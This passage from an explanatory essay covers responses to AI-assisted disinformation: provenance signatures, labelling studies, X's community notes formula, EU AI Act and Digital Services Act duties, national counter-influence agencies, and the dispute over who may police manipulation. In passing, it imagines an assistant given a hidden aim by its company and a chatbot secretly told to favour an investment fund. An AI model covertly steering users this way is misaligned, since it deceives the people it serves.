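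Monitoring after release has the clear advantage of dealing with what people do rather than what they might do. But it cannot reach an operator who runs a freely available model on his own computer. It is also a weak safeguard against a company that gives its own assistant a hidden aim, because the company would be monitoring itself.

### Flags, provenance records and labels

Chatbots can also flag claims that have few or weak sources. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Talarico video, Jessica Brandt argues that AI companies should make them do this, as many search engines do, especially just before an election. Counting sources would be a poor trigger, because the flood official's warning and a whistleblower's first report each have only one. It would be more useful to tell the user who made the claim, when, and whether anyone had confirmed it. Nobody seems to have measured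 how much such a notice changes what people believe.

Provenance records help people to recognise genuine material. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose steering committee includes OpenAI. A camera or program computes a short code from the contents of a file and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has since altered the file, its code no longer matches the signed one.

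This could weaken the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it harder to dismiss a recording with an intact signature. But a screenshot usually loses the record and most files have never had one, so a missing record does not prove that a file is fake. A signature also shows only where a file came from, not whether it misleads. A genuine photograph of last year's flood would still pass the check if someone posted it as tonight's. A person who leaks a recording of a crime may also have good reason to remove anything that could identify the phone.

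Labels are simpler. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested them on Americans who read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, others saw one naming a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

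Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. In another, people rated the AI as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These findings may be compatible, since people can rate a message as less persuasive and still move towards its conclusion.

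A label saying only that a machine wrote a message also gives the reader little reason to resist it, because she still doesn't know what the sender wants or what he left out. Orchinik and Rand's warning, which mentioned such motives, did reduce opinion change. The two experiments differ in other ways, since one used a single message and the other a conversation, but a label naming the sponsor and its aim would be worth testing.

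Labelling some content can also change how people judge the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people thought the headlines without warnings were more accurate. If honest publishers label their AI images and propagandists don't, an unlabelled fake may look more genuine than it would if nobody used labels.

### Notes written by other users

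Community notes, which X uses and Meta has adopted in the United States, leave the judgement to ordinary users. They propose short notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. X does not simply publish the most popular notes, because the larger political side would then win every time. Its program predicts each rating with this formula:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is in itself. The program infers a viewpoint for each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) from the pattern of ratings. Suppose only left-leaning raters like a note. The match between their viewpoint and the note's explains the high ratings, so i_n stays low. If people from both sides like the note, viewpoint can't explain the high ratings, so i_n rises. In the design that X published, a note appears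 once i_n passes about 0.4.

Under this system, no official or company decides what is true, which appeals to people who fear censorship. However, it is slow. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most sharing happens early. Most proposed notes never appear, often because the two sides do not agree, and agreement is hardest to find on political claims.

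### What European law now requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Deepfakes need a clear label, and so does AI-generated text published on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Makers of generative systems must also put a machine-readable mark in the output. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to meet this last duty (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), so all of these duties now apply. An amending law in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it kept the August date for transparency.

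Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, several national authorities will interpret the duties and may disagree. But companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules.

The exceptions to Article 50's labelling rules matter for influence operations. Satire and art face lighter requirements, and text needs no label if an editor has approved it, according to the trade site Net Influencer. If a European outlet printed an article like the ones the Iranian operators polished with AI, the editor's approval would probably remove the need for a label. A chatbot with a secret instruction to favour one investment fund would have to tell users that it was an AI system, but Article 50 would not require it to disclose the instruction. Article 5's separate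 ban on harmful manipulation might apply.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, reduce the risks they find, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not make false statements illegal. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, for three breaches that did not depend on whether any post was true: selling blue ticks that misled users about who had been verified, keeping a poor archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers.

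Enforcement is uneven. EU DisinfoLab reports that nearly one in five of about 1,200 TikTok videos on Spain's 2026 election spread claims of electoral fraud, while the Spanish regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act. The Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025 to improve cooperation through a new centre for sharing warnings, a network of fact-checkers and a protocol for serious incidents during elections. Because the Shield is a plan rather than a law, much depends on what national governments choose to share.

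### Public agencies in Europe and the United States

Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022. The agency looks for foreign campaigns that aim to mislead the Swedish public, warns about them, and trains local authorities and journalists. One early case was the false story that Swedish social workers were kidnapping Muslim children. Some of the parents who complained lived in Sweden and had lost custody of their children, and extremists abroad spread the story to a much larger audience. The agency could respond to the foreign campaign, but the parents were still entitled to complain.

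France's agency, Viginum, began work in 2021 under a decree that defines its targets narrowly. A foreign state or group must be involved, directly or indirectly, and the claims being spread must be plainly inaccurate or misleading and capable of harming the nation's fundamental interests. The spreading must also be deliberate, large-scale, and artificial or automated. Viginum publishes technical evidence, as it did when it exposed part of the Pravda network in 2024, but it cannot remove posts.

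The United States has closed most of its equivalents. In February 2025 the Attorney General disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, accusing it of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts that would end the Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate office. By the 2026 midterms, the public relied heavily on a university researcher and private companies to learn who was behind the Talarico video. Independent investigators can do this well, but they can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or demand records from a bank.

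### The dispute over authority

Rubio's accusation is part of an older argument that if officials may act against "manipulation", and nobody can define the word precisely, they can use that power against their critics. Even well-meaning authorities make mistakes. In early 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and the American government were taking a laboratory origin more seriously. The claims were not necessarily right, but neither Facebook nor the experts it consulted knew enough to justify removing them.

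It is also hard to tell whether officials who contact a platform are informing or threatening it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court dismissed a case about such contacts because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals at issue. The court did not decide where persuasion ends and coercion begins, so officials and platforms still have no clear rule for such cases.

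One way to narrow the power is to act only against material that could do real damage. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* applied such a test to 112 pieces of AI-made material that had circulated in Britain. It judged 94 of them substantially false or misleading, but only 46 to have a substantial potential for specific harmful consequences. A rule based on falsehood alone would cover about twice as many items, though the sample was not representative. Full Fact's list of harms also includes changes in attitudes to climate policy and in social and political attitudes generally. Fraud and violence are fairly clear harms, but a government could claim that almost any successful opposition campaign had changed political attitudes in a harmful way.

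Defenders of regulation usually offer a different limit. They say the rules can target conduct, such as hiding who runs a campaign, pretending to be someone else or taking direction from a foreign state, and leave opinions alone. An official can often establish such conduct without deciding whether a claim is true. The fine on X for its blue ticks fits this description. So does the definition of cognitive security as protection from "external manipulation" in the EU Institute for Security Studies' *Smoke and mirrors* (2025).

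These limits are clearer than "manipulation", but each can restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Dissidents and whistleblowers hide their names for safety. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Russia has used a law on "foreign agents" since 2012 to burden charities and independent newspapers. Foreign direction is also hard to prove in public when the evidence comes from intelligence agencies.

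Governments do not always limit themselves to regulating conduct, either. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, although both were openly Russian, and the ban covers their accurate reports as well as their false ones. Arcom, France's media regulator, has ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block sanctioned Russian accounts. EU DisinfoLab reports that during the 2027 presidential election Arcom will also apply television's rules on political balance to leading YouTube and social media creators, who are French and speak openly under their own names.

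### An open campaign with true claims

Suppose the shopkeepers in the resident's town are tired of losing trade whenever the flood official tells everyone to leave. They print a leaflet, sign it and pay for it themselves. It lists eight nights when he gave a warning and the river stayed within its banks, and four nights when the river flooded without a warning. Every entry is correct, but the leaflet omits the 16 nights when he gave a warning and the river flooded.

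A reader who mistakes the list for the full record will conclude that his warnings are worthless. The next time he warns of a flood, she will keep her estimate of the chance at 20% and stay at home, as she did after the smear. With the full record, she would raise it to 67% and leave.

| Case | Hidden organiser | False identity | Foreign direction | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Talarico video | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
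| An openly Russian state broadcaster | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| An anonymous, accurate pamphlet about unsafe water | Yes | No | No | No |
| The shopkeepers' leaflet | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the three conduct rules covers the leaflet. Viginum and the Swedish agency would have no reason to look at it, because nobody foreign is involved. Even if a chatbot had drafted it, the AI Act's labelling duty would not apply, provided the shopkeepers had reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for the text. The defenders' reply therefore answers the fear of censorship, because the shopkeepers may say what they like. But the rules do less to protect judgement, since the leaflet could keep as many people at home as a forgery would.

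Rules against covert conduct may leave a large gap. In the study of vaccine links on Facebook, unflagged stories did far more to discourage vaccination than flagged falsehoods did. Mainstream outlets published some of the most widely read unflagged stories, and such rules would not have applied to those outlets.

The law punishes selective truth in some settings. American securities law forbids a company to leave out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading to investors, and drug advertisements must mention risks as well as benefits. These rules work tolerably well because the seller knows the missing facts, the buyer relies on them, and a court can ask whether they mattered to a particular purchase. Political campaigns have no agreed list of facts that every speaker must include. If the town council fined the shopkeepers for omitting 16 correct warnings, people could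 reasonably ask why the council's own leaflets never mention the cost of the false alarms.

The flood service is the natural authority on floods, but it is also the target of the leaflet's criticism. If it could decide that the leaflet was manipulative, it would be judging its own case. The leaflet may also do some good, since eight needless evacuations are expensive and the complaint might lead the council to buy a better gauge.

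A public answer avoids this problem. The official can publish every warning and every flood he missed, and an independent body such as a statistics office can check the figures. A newspaper or a community note can put the 16 correct warnings beside the eight false alarms. The shopkeepers can still argue that warnings that are right two times in three are not worth the lost trade. These measures depend on people seeing the answer before the next storm, so the official would do better to publish the record every year than to wait for somebody to attack it.
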